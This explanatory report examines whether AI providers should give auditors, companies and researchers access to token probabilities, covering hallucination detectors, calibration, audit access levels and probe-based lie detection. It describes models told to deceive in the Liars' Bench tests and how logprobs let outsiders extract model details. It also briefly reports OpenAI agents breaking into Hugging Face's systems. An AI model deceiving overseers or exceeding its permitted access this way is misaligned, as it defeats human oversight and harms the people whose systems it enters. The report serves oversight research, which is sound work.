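# Should AI providers give outside overseers access to token probabilities?

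## What are token probabilities, and who outside the provider would use them?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each one, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Most chatbot users see only the text. The provider, the company that runs the model, can also return the probabilities through its application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send prompts and receive replies. Providers differ in whether they do this and for which models.

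Companies that build on a model, auditors, academics and government testers want token probabilities to check how the model behaves. Providers have reasons to withhold them, because researchers have used them to recover private facts about commercial models and a rival can use them to train a copy.

### The last step of text generation

Before a model picks a token, its layers condense the text so far into one list of numbers, the internal vector, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The model then multiplies this vector by its last layer of weights, the output projection matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row produces that token's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative and of any size.

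For example, a toy model might have a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of three city names. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", its internal vector might be (1, 1), with matrix rows of (1, 1) for Canberra, (0, 1) for Sydney and (1, −1) for Melbourne. Multiplying each row by the vector, entry by entry, and adding the products gives logits of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne.

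The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In symbols, if the logits are z₁ to z_l, token *i* has probability

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_l)).

APIs usually return the natural logarithm of this probability, called the logprob. For the toy model, the total is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1.00 = 11.11, which gives the following results.

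| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Sydney | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −1.41 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −2.41 |

A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and more negative logprobs mean less likely tokens. The software running the model then picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

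Logprobs preserve almost all the information in the logits. Neighbouring logits in the table differ by exactly 1, and so do neighbouring logprobs. Softmax discards only the overall level of the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same probabilities. Researchers who want logits can therefore usually use logprobs instead.

The list is often summarized by its entropy, a single number that measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is the sum of each probability times its logprob, with the sign changed. The toy model's entropy is about 0.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if the model were certain of Canberra, and about 1.10, the maximum for three tokens, if the model gave all three cities equal probability.

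Real models have the same structure at a much larger size. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). Its 32,000 logits all derive from a few thousand numbers, so they cannot all vary independently. In the toy model, likewise, Melbourne's logit equals Canberra's minus twice Sydney's for every prompt, because the matrix rows are related in the same way. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that a model's logits always lie in a space with no more dimensions than its internal vector. Extraction research starts from this fact.

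### How much of the list an outsider sees

"Access to token probabilities" can mean three things. Full probabilities cover every token in the vocabulary at each position. Top-k probabilities cover only the *k* most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a maximum of 5, and the company's current API reference, *Create chat completion*, allows up to 20, though support varies by model. The narrowest form of access gives only the probability of the chosen token.

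*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, gives an example in which a model labels a restaurant review and returns logprobs for its three most likely tokens: −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". These convert to probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. The remaining probability, roughly 1%, is on tokens that the response does not list.

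The missing 1% hardly matters here, but in other cases the missing probability can matter a good deal. Suppose the top 5 tokens hold 90% of the probability, in a vocabulary of 100,000. The remaining 10% contributes about 0.23 nats to the entropy if it sits on a single token, and about 1.38 if it is spread evenly over all the other tokens. An overseer with top-5 access knows that the contribution lies in that range but cannot compute the exact entropy. With only the chosen token's probability, the overseer cannot even tell whether the model had one serious alternative or thousands of weak ones.

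An API may return probabilities only for text that the model has just written, or also for text that the user supplies. Probabilities for supplied text let an evaluator measure how likely the model was to produce a given sentence. Logprobs add, so if the tokens in a two-token answer have logprobs of −0.41 and −1.41, the whole answer has a logprob of −1.82, a probability of about 16%. Many standard tests rely on probabilities for supplied text, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The evaluator computes a logprob for each option in a multiple-choice question and counts the likeliest option as the model's answer, without asking the model to write anything.

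### Calibration and AUROC

A token probability estimates how likely a piece of text is to come next, and doesn't directly measure whether the text is true. A model might give "Sydney" a high probability as the capital of Australia because people often make that mistake. A model that reliably gets the answer right might also split its probability between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", so that neither wording has a high probability.

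Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a confidence of 80%. It is well calibrated at that level if it gets 80 right. If it gets only 55 right, it is overconfident, and a company that relies on the 80% figure will accept 45 errors when it expected 20.

Many overseers need something less demanding, a score that is higher for bad answers than for good ones, so that they know which to look at first. The usual measure of such a score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a random positive case (here, a bad answer) a higher score than a random negative one. If a detector scores two wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers at 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is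 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

A model can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model is wrong half the time, and assigns 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1.0 because every right answer gets a higher probability than every wrong one, but the answers it gives 95% are never right. An overseer could still use these probabilities, but only after learning from labelled examples that 95% indicates a wrong answer from this model. An overseer also can't determine from AUROC alone where to set the threshold for flagging answers, or how many false alarms a given threshold will produce.

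### Four kinds of overseer

**A company monitoring a model it deploys**, such as a bank or hospital that builds a service on someone else's model, has to decide whether to trust each answer. Dong suggests two rules for classification tasks. One sends an item to a human when the gap between the top two logprobs is small, and the other accepts an answer only above a set confidence, such as 90%. Dong also suggests averaging the logprobs over an answer to judge how well retrieved documents support it. The confidence rule and the average use only the chosen tokens' logprobs, and the gap rule uses the top two, so none of these methods requires the full list. The company does need logprobs with every live response, from the same model version its customers are using.

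**A contracted auditor.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent firms verify AI developers' safety and security claims, using non-public information under strict confidentiality terms. It lists dozens of things a developer might give auditors access to, including a query interface that returns output probabilities and logits, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, internal activations, training records and staff interviews. The contract settles how many of the others come with the probabilities, and that can be very few. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and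 they could not query the main model involved.

**Independent researchers**, such as academics and non-profit groups, mostly have no contract with the provider. They use the public API and pay for it themselves, and Biderman and colleagues point out that large test suites are hardest to afford for the researchers whose results would be most credible. These researchers especially need probabilities for text they supply, because many established tests depend on them. If an API doesn't return these, researchers must either have the model write a response and extract the answer by pattern-matching, which adds noise from formatting and wording, or trust the developer's own figures.

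**A government testing body.** The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, chiefly for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, and they have little time to do it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The paper argues that probabilities partly compensate for the short time, because the tester can read off a quantity that would otherwise take repeated sampling to estimate. In the toy example, a tester who sees only text and asks 100 times will find "Melbourne" about 9 times, give or take 3. Halving the margin of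 error on that rate takes 400 attempts. A tester with probabilities reads 0.09 from a single query. This helps most when a few tokens determine the outcome, and much less when success means finishing a long task.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Discussions of oversight usually sort access into levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) names these levels with terms from software testing. With black-box access, an overseer can choose inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the overseer can also examine the whole system, including its weights and internal activations, and train it further. Grey-box access covers everything in between, and the paper classes token probabilities as grey-box. It treats documents, training data and internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access, which an overseer might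 have with or without the other kinds.

Researchers disagree about how much access an overseer should have. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system under audit. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs much more access.

Token probabilities are the first level of access beyond text. Goyal and colleagues order access to language models from the reply alone, to the probabilities of its tokens, to the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. "Grey-box" is a loose label. It covers both an API that returns one logprob per token and an arrangement that exposes every logit, which reveals far more. Authors also define the categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count some kinds of further training as grey-box, whereas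 Casper and colleagues call all of it white-box. Security researchers, including Carlini and colleagues, often use "black-box" for any model that they can reach only through an API, even one that returns logprobs. It is therefore safer to describe an overseer's access by the numbers they receive than by these labels.

### The dispute

Goyal and colleagues describe auditors seeking more access and companies resisting, citing trade secrets and privacy. Token probabilities are an awkward case because the same numbers can help a monitor judge whether an answer is reliable and help an extractor learn about the weights that produced it. Finlayson and colleagues accept that providers may regard this leakage as a bug to patch, but would prefer them to keep it, since it lets outsiders check up on the model. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, concede that an evaluator could use logprobs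 to work out a model's hidden dimension. A provider cannot easily tell monitors from extractors through a public API. It sees an account, a prompt and a request for probabilities, and an honest researcher running a large test suite may send as many strange prompts as someone trying to extract the model. A contract with a named auditor at least establishes who is asking, but most of the companies and researchers who want the probabilities have no such contract.

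## How well do token probabilities reveal hallucinations?

A company that deploys a language model mostly wants token probabilities to catch wrong answers before a customer acts on them. Researchers call a wrong answer a hallucination when the model writes it as fluently as a right one. Many also use the word for statements that a supplied document does not support, even if they are true. Token probabilities flag wrong answers to short factual questions fairly well, with almost no extra computation. They are much less reliable for long answers and for answers that follow written reasoning.

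### Five detectors

The simplest detector averages the logprobs of the tokens in an answer. Suppose an answer has six tokens, and the model gave five of them a probability of 99% and the last, a date, 30%. The average logprob is −0.21, which converts back to a probability of about 81%. In a 30-token answer with the same uncertain date, the average converts to about 95%, because the 29 high-probability tokens outweigh the date. Adding the logprobs instead gives the logprob of the whole answer, but that falls with every extra token, so longer answers score lower even when they are right.

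The lowest token probability avoids this dilution and is 30% for both answers. But it also drops when an answer contains unlikely but harmless wording, such as an uncommon adjective.

A third detector, from *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026), uses the entropy at the first token that carries any content, skipping spaces and openings such as "Answer:". The reasoning is that the first word of a short factual answer usually commits the model to one person, place or date. The detector keeps the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy H. The confidence score is 1 − H / log 100, which is 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely and 1 when a single token has all the probability.

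All three scores ignore which tokens carry the probabilities. A 60/40 split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" has the same entropy as a 60/40 split between "Canberra" and "It" (the start of "It is Canberra"), but only the first is a warning sign. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of earlier detectors that use only probabilities, and adds the tokens as an input. Overseers need no further access for this if an API already returns each candidate token with its logprob.

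The fourth detector has the model grade its own answer. The overseer shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this score P(True). It requires one more short query.

Semantic entropy, the fifth, merges answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with 0.4 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or about 0.94 nats. That is close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, although 90% of the probability is on the right city. Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to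 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33 nats.

In practice nobody can list every possible answer, so the overseer samples several. A second model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The overseer adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. A simpler version needs only the text of the answers, because it uses the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities. If nine samples out of ten mean Paris and one means Lyon, this version also gives 0.33.

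### Results up to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. P(True) also gave encouraging results on open questions, and improved when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before grading one. They then trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

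The best-known test of semantic entropy is by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They sampled ten answers to each question from six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions on subjects including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True).

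The version of semantic entropy that needs only text performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities. Researchers used the text-only version for GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time. The similar performance weakens the case for access, since a company willing to pay for ten samples per question could get most of the benefit without probabilities.

### Comparisons with text-only methods

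An overseer who sees only text has three main options: sample several answers and measure how far they agree, ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or have a second model judge the answer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, says that asking for confidence takes little compute but is only as reliable as the model's calibration.

Gabriel and Wang compared first-token entropy with agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers and with stated confidence. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families) on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Mean AUROC was 0.820 for first-token entropy, 0.793 for agreement and 0.700 for stated confidence. The lead over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six pairs of model and question set, so the two methods are better described as level. But first-token entropy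 requires only one answer, while the agreement method requires eleven and a separate model to compare meanings. Combining the two signals raised AUROC by only 0.021, which suggests that they mostly reflect the same uncertainty.

Those are small models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, tested larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The study computed every score from the same set of sampled answers, ten per question for text and 20 for images of cheques, so it measures what probabilities add for a company that already pays for repeated sampling. The table gives AUROC for GPT-5.4, the newest model tested.

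| Task (number of questions) | Semantic entropy (text only) | Graded similarity (text only) | TopK (probabilities) | CoCoA (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts (200) | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 |
| Ambiguous trivia (198) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Combining several facts (199) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 |
| Reading comprehension (200) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 |
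| Summaries of financial texts (171) | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 |
| Multi-part questions on long documents (30) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
| Reading handwritten cheques (154) | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 |
| Mean | 0.550 | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.677 |

The graded method measures how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting answers into groups. TopK normally adds the average token entropy to a measure of how much the average logprob varies between samples. GPT-5.4 returned only the chosen token's logprob, so the entropy term was zero and TopK used only the variation. CoCoA multiplies an answer's improbability by its average dissimilarity from the other samples.

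Using token probabilities raises the average AUROC by about 0.05 over the better text-only method. For GPT-4.1-mini the gain is about the same, from 0.57 to 0.63. A text-only score came first in only one of the 26 usable combinations of model and task. On every task, the interval around the leading score overlaps with that of at least one other method, so the ranking of individual methods is uncertain, but the general advantage of having probabilities looks real.

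A gain of 0.05 is modest in practice. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the company tolerates false alarms on 5% of right answers. A detector that performs at the TopK average then catches about 18% of wrong answers, while one at the text-only average catches about 13%. The gap is wider on the finance questions, roughly 21% versus 7%.

Other studies are less favourable to probabilities. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two compressed 3-billion-parameter models on 200 trivia questions each. It found no statistically clear difference in performance among four measures: the probability gap between the top two tokens, semantic entropy, another sampling method and a crude count of overlapping words between samples. The word count had the highest AUROC on one of the models, 0.836. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of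 Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that agreement among samples beat a probability score on every dataset for both models tested. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reported the most negative result. Average probability, entropy and P(True) all scored between 0.41 and 0.50 on two older 7-billion-parameter models, no better than guessing.

None of these comparisons includes a second model as judge, but *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a process reward model, a model trained to grade steps of reasoning. The paper tests eight open models on mathematics and reports expected calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the judge's error was 6 to 10 points, against 36 to 44 for the average logprob of the whole response (converted to a probability). On the harder AIME contest, the judge's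 error rose to 23 to 31 points, against 32 to 43. The judge was better on both, but its advantage was much smaller on the harder problems, where a company would most want help.

A judge also makes confident errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures these separately, as the share of a judge's mistakes made with at least 90% confidence.

### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

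Every detector that measures a model's uncertainty fails when the model consistently gives a wrong answer high probability. Farquhar and colleagues tried to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and warned that their method does not help with misconceptions a model has learned from its training data.

Repeated errors are common. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, the share of wrong answers for which all the samples had the same meaning ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in all those cases. Token probabilities can help detect some of these errors, because a model can write the same wrong date ten times while giving it only moderate probability. On six of the seven tasks, the typical wrong answer in this group still had a higher TopK score than the typical right one. But between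 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, looked more certain than the typical right answer.

In an earlier study, *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), log probabilities were even less useful for answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed. A score based on them had an AUROC near 0.5 in almost every test and 0.607 at best. Entropy did better on the same answers.

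The usual reply is to check the answer against something other than the model. Gabriel and Wang recommend using their score as a first filter that takes little compute, followed by document retrieval, verification or human review. But a confident error passes the filter, so it never reaches the later checks.

Access to a model's internal vectors may help more than access to token probabilities. *MultiHaluDet* reports an AUROC of about 0.98 on one benchmark for a detector that uses these vectors, on the same two models for which probabilities were useless. But that detector was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark. A simpler detector of this kind, which Farquhar and colleagues used as a baseline, performed worse when the questions differed from its training examples.

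### Calibration after post-training

Developers first train a model to predict text, which rewards it for giving each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage, post-training, does not reward accurate probabilities in the same way, so answers to which a chatbot gives an 80% probability may not be right 80% of the time.

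Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how the prompt affects token scores in 20 settings, pairing five open models with four question sets. They scored each answer by the average logprob of its tokens, converted to a probability. Under the prompt that had produced the answers, the average score was 0.73, and it exceeded the models' accuracy in all 20 settings. When they scored the same answers after a bare question, the average fell to 0.15 and was below accuracy in 18 settings. The ranking of the answers changed too. AUROC, which measures how well scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, was 0.757 under the original prompt and 0.568 after the bare question, compared with 0.702 for the models' stated confidence.

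Token probabilities can beat stated confidence or clearly lose to it, depending on how the overseer collects them. A company that records logprobs as the model writes is better placed than an outside researcher who scores finished answers under a different prompt, and who may get numbers hardly better than guessing. The effect was weaker in versions of the models without post-training, where it was statistically clear in 11 settings instead of 19. That fits the suspicion that post-training harms calibration but doesn't show by how much.

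A company that has labelled examples can correct overconfidence fairly easily. Temperature scaling, a standard method, converts each confidence *c* to log(*c* / (1 − *c*)), divides by a constant T and converts back. With T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and one of 95% becomes 81%. The company chooses the T that gives the lowest calibration error on its own examples. The correction makes a threshold of 90% mean what it should, but it doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't raise AUROC. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) confirmed this for a related method in all 22 combinations of model and task it tried.

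Retraining the model can also improve the order. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), further training for calibration raised the AUROC of a probability-based confidence score from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it cut calibration error from 30.5 points to 18.2 for stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer. But a customer who can only send queries cannot retrain the model.

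A third reply combines stated confidence with probabilities. When a model writes "85%", the overseer can compute an expected value from the probabilities of all the digits it might have written. This helps because stated confidence is coarse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) tested the combined method on four classification datasets with the open model Qwen3-32B. The method's AUROC was 0.009 higher than that of plain stated confidence and 0.047 higher than that of token logprobs. If the 0.009 gain is typical, a company without logprobs loses little on such tasks, provided it can recalibrate the model's stated confidence.

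### Long answers with many claims

A single score for a page of text is of limited use, because the page may contain twenty true claims and one false one. Farquhar and colleagues handled this by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of the answers. This worked better than simply asking a model to check the claim, and better than a version of P(True). But with two questions per claim, checking a biography of seven claims takes 42 further answers.

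Scores for whole responses have often been poor at detecting hallucinations. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 detectors on four tasks with three older open models. Most detectors worked moderately well or better on short factual answers. Most performed close to chance on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other responses of about 200 tokens that should stick to a supplied document. For the largest model, Llama-2-13B, response length was the best predictor on that task, with an AUROC of 0.75. The model's hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of responses to 85% among the longest fifth.

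A detector's rank on one task also barely predicted its rank on another. A bank that finds a good detector for customer questions therefore has to test it again before using it on document summaries. The probability of the whole response was still a strong baseline overall, and the researchers recommend trying it first where probabilities are available.

### Answers that follow reasoning

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The trace usually contains the answer, so the model then assigns high probability to the final answer's tokens whether or not the reasoning was sound.

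Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) showed this in *The Cost of Reasoning*, using open models that take images and text. They scored each detector by how well it picks out answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On visual mathematics problems, the probability of the answer scored 0.43 when Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly and 0.22 when the prompt asked it to reason first. It scored 0.01 for a version of the model with built-in reasoning, although that version got many more problems right. Agreement among ten samples rose from 0.35 to 0.68 to 0.77 across the same three setups. The answer's probability dropped less on a set of expert-level exam questions, where it scored 0.36 for the reasoning version, down from 0.45.

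They then tested the explanation directly by blanking out every mention of the final answer in the trace and recomputing the answer's probability on 3,900 questions about images. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

Averaging over the whole trace doesn't solve the problem either. In Li and colleagues' mathematics tests, three such scores had average calibration errors between 33 and 42 points, about as bad as stated confidence at 35. They also ran a second model over the same trace and counted the tokens where the two models' probabilities differed sharply. This count alone reduced the error to 13 points.

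*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that the way token uncertainty rises and falls along the reasoning trace strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct in mathematics and logic. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses only the trace's wording, comparing how often the model hedges with how often it checks its work. It reaches AUROCs from 0.77 for a small model to 0.84 for one with 120 billion parameters. Both methods need a visible trace, as does blanking out the answer, so overseers can't use any of the three if the provider hides the trace, even if it returns logprobs for the answer.

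An overseer then has to rely on stated confidence and repeated sampling. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested both on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026). Stated confidence from one run had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in science and engineering and 0.69 in the humanities. Averaging stated confidence and agreement over two runs raised these to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75. Using eight runs instead of two added only 0.02 to 0.04.

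### Short lists of probabilities

APIs that return probabilities usually return only a few per token. On the evidence so far, a few seem to be enough for catching hallucinations, so a company has little reason to demand the full list for that purpose. Pawar and colleagues recomputed their scores for GPT-4.1-mini with one to five candidates per token. On finance and law questions, TopK's AUROC was 0.621 with one candidate, 0.704 with two, 0.721 with three and 0.735 with five. On reading comprehension, extra candidates made no difference. CoCoA uses only the chosen token's logprob, and one version of it had an AUROC of 0.704 on the finance questions. Gabriel and Wang used 100 candidates, five times the maximum in OpenAI's API, and did not test shorter lists.

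### What a company pays when probabilities are missing

| Method | Needs probabilities? | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average logprob, lowest probability or first-token entropy | Yes | None |
| P(True) | Yes | One short query |
| Stated confidence | No | A few more tokens, or one short query |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | No | Usually 5 to 10 more answers, plus a comparison of meanings |
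| Second model as judge | No | One pass by another model |

A company that pays one cent per answer for a million answers a month spends $10,000. Checking every answer against ten further samples would add $100,000. The company could use logprobs to pick the most doubtful tenth of answers and check only those, which would add $10,000. Without logprobs, it could pick the tenth by stated confidence, which was the weaker guide in Gabriel and Wang's tests (0.700 against 0.820 for logprobs).

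When token probabilities are unavailable, some methods use other models to estimate uncertainty. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a small proxy to approximate the commercial model's likely outputs, then measures the proxy's uncertainty. This method beat the strongest text-only methods by an average of 18.2% in AUROC, without repeated sampling. But training the proxy is a form of distillation, so a provider that withholds probabilities to discourage copying gives honest customers some reason to copy. Li and colleagues ran two outside models over DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning and counted the places where the two disagreed. Using that count to correct DeepSeek's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 32–40 points to 14–16. This method again requires a visible reasoning trace.

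Lacking token probabilities matters most for companies that answer large volumes of short factual questions with a model that does not reason first, since the probabilities match ten-sample methods in that setting without extra sampling. It matters less for reasoning models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) noted that most closed reasoning models gave no access to logits in mid-2025. The probabilities of their final answers might have been poor guides anyway. A second run is more worthwhile for those models, though it requires another full reasoning trace for every answer.

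## What do token probabilities add to checks for deception, misuse and rare behaviour?

Besides honest mistakes, auditors and government testers look for whether a model lies, whether people are using it to cause harm, and how often it does something dangerous that a short test would miss. Token probabilities improve lie detection modestly and add little to misuse monitoring, where the main tool needs only text. They help most with estimating how often a model does things that are too rare to sample.

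### Two audits of toy classifiers

Goyal and colleagues tested how much each level of access helps an auditor. In each of three audits, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how much data it had and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times. Access was cumulative, so a probe with access to hidden layers also had the output scores. The experiment can inform rules on access, but an auditor could not run it in the field because it requires full access to the audited models and known correct answers. A better probe might also get more out of the same access.

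Two of the audits used toy yes-or-no classifiers with five inputs and three small hidden layers. These models have no tokens, so the closest equivalent to a token probability is the logit behind the answer, which converts directly into the probability of a yes.

In the first audit, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in a classifier's average prediction. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs, because the gap is calculated from their averages. An auditor checking whether a lending model approves one group more often should ask for a larger query allowance before asking for logits.

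The second audit tested whether a probe could detect a developer cheating by reporting the model's response to a different input instead of its real response to the query. The researchers chose each substitute input so that it flipped the answer but kept the logit about the same size. With yes/no answers alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or computing power the probe had. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, the logit added 0.08 to AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05.

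The 0.08 figure depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant, the researchers substituted the nearest input that had the opposite answer. Those inputs lay close to the classifier's decision boundary, so their logits were close to zero, which made the manipulation detectable almost every time. The careful version still assumes that the developer passes on genuine scores for the wrong input. A developer could instead invent both the answer and its probability, which the experiment doesn't cover.

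### Lie detection in four language models

The third audit used four real, open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. In the training conversations, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

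At the lowest level of access, the probe had only the text. The next level added eight numbers that summarize the reply: the mean, minimum and spread of the logprobs, the mean and maximum entropy, the share of tokens with a probability above 50%, the logprob of stopping where the reply stopped, and the reply's length. Higher levels added hidden layers, starting near the output. The table gives the mean AUROC with 3,000 labelled conversations and the largest probe.

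| Model | Text | Adding logprobs | Adding the last hidden layer | Adding five deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Mean | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

The study tested seven amounts of data, from 100 to 3,000 conversations. On average across them, logprobs added about 0.04 and the last hidden layer added a further 0.13. If we make the same bell-curve assumption as for hallucination detectors and allow false alarms on 5% of honest replies, the means in the table imply that a detector would catch about 46% of lies from text, 58% with logprobs and 90% with one hidden layer.

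The gain from logprobs varies a lot between models. With 3,000 conversations, it was about 0.09 on Mistral and less than 0.01 on Gemma. With 100 conversations, it was close to zero on both Gemma and Qwen. A regulator that based access rules on the Mistral results would overestimate the gain on Gemma.

Logprobs can partly replace labelled data, which is expensive to collect. A probe trained with logprobs on 1,000 conversations scored 0.871, slightly better than one trained on text alone with 3,000 conversations. But logprobs can't replace hidden layers. A probe using one hidden layer scored 0.924 with 100 conversations, while one using logprobs scored 0.904 with 3,000.

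Six of the eight numbers use only the reply's length and the logprobs of its tokens, so some commercial APIs could supply them. The other two measure entropy and need the full list of probabilities. The study scored all eight together, so it is unclear how much an auditor would lose without entropy.

Other studies give conflicting evidence on how much access to a model's internals helps. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box deception detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones. They also cite an auditing exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

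### Lies of a new kind

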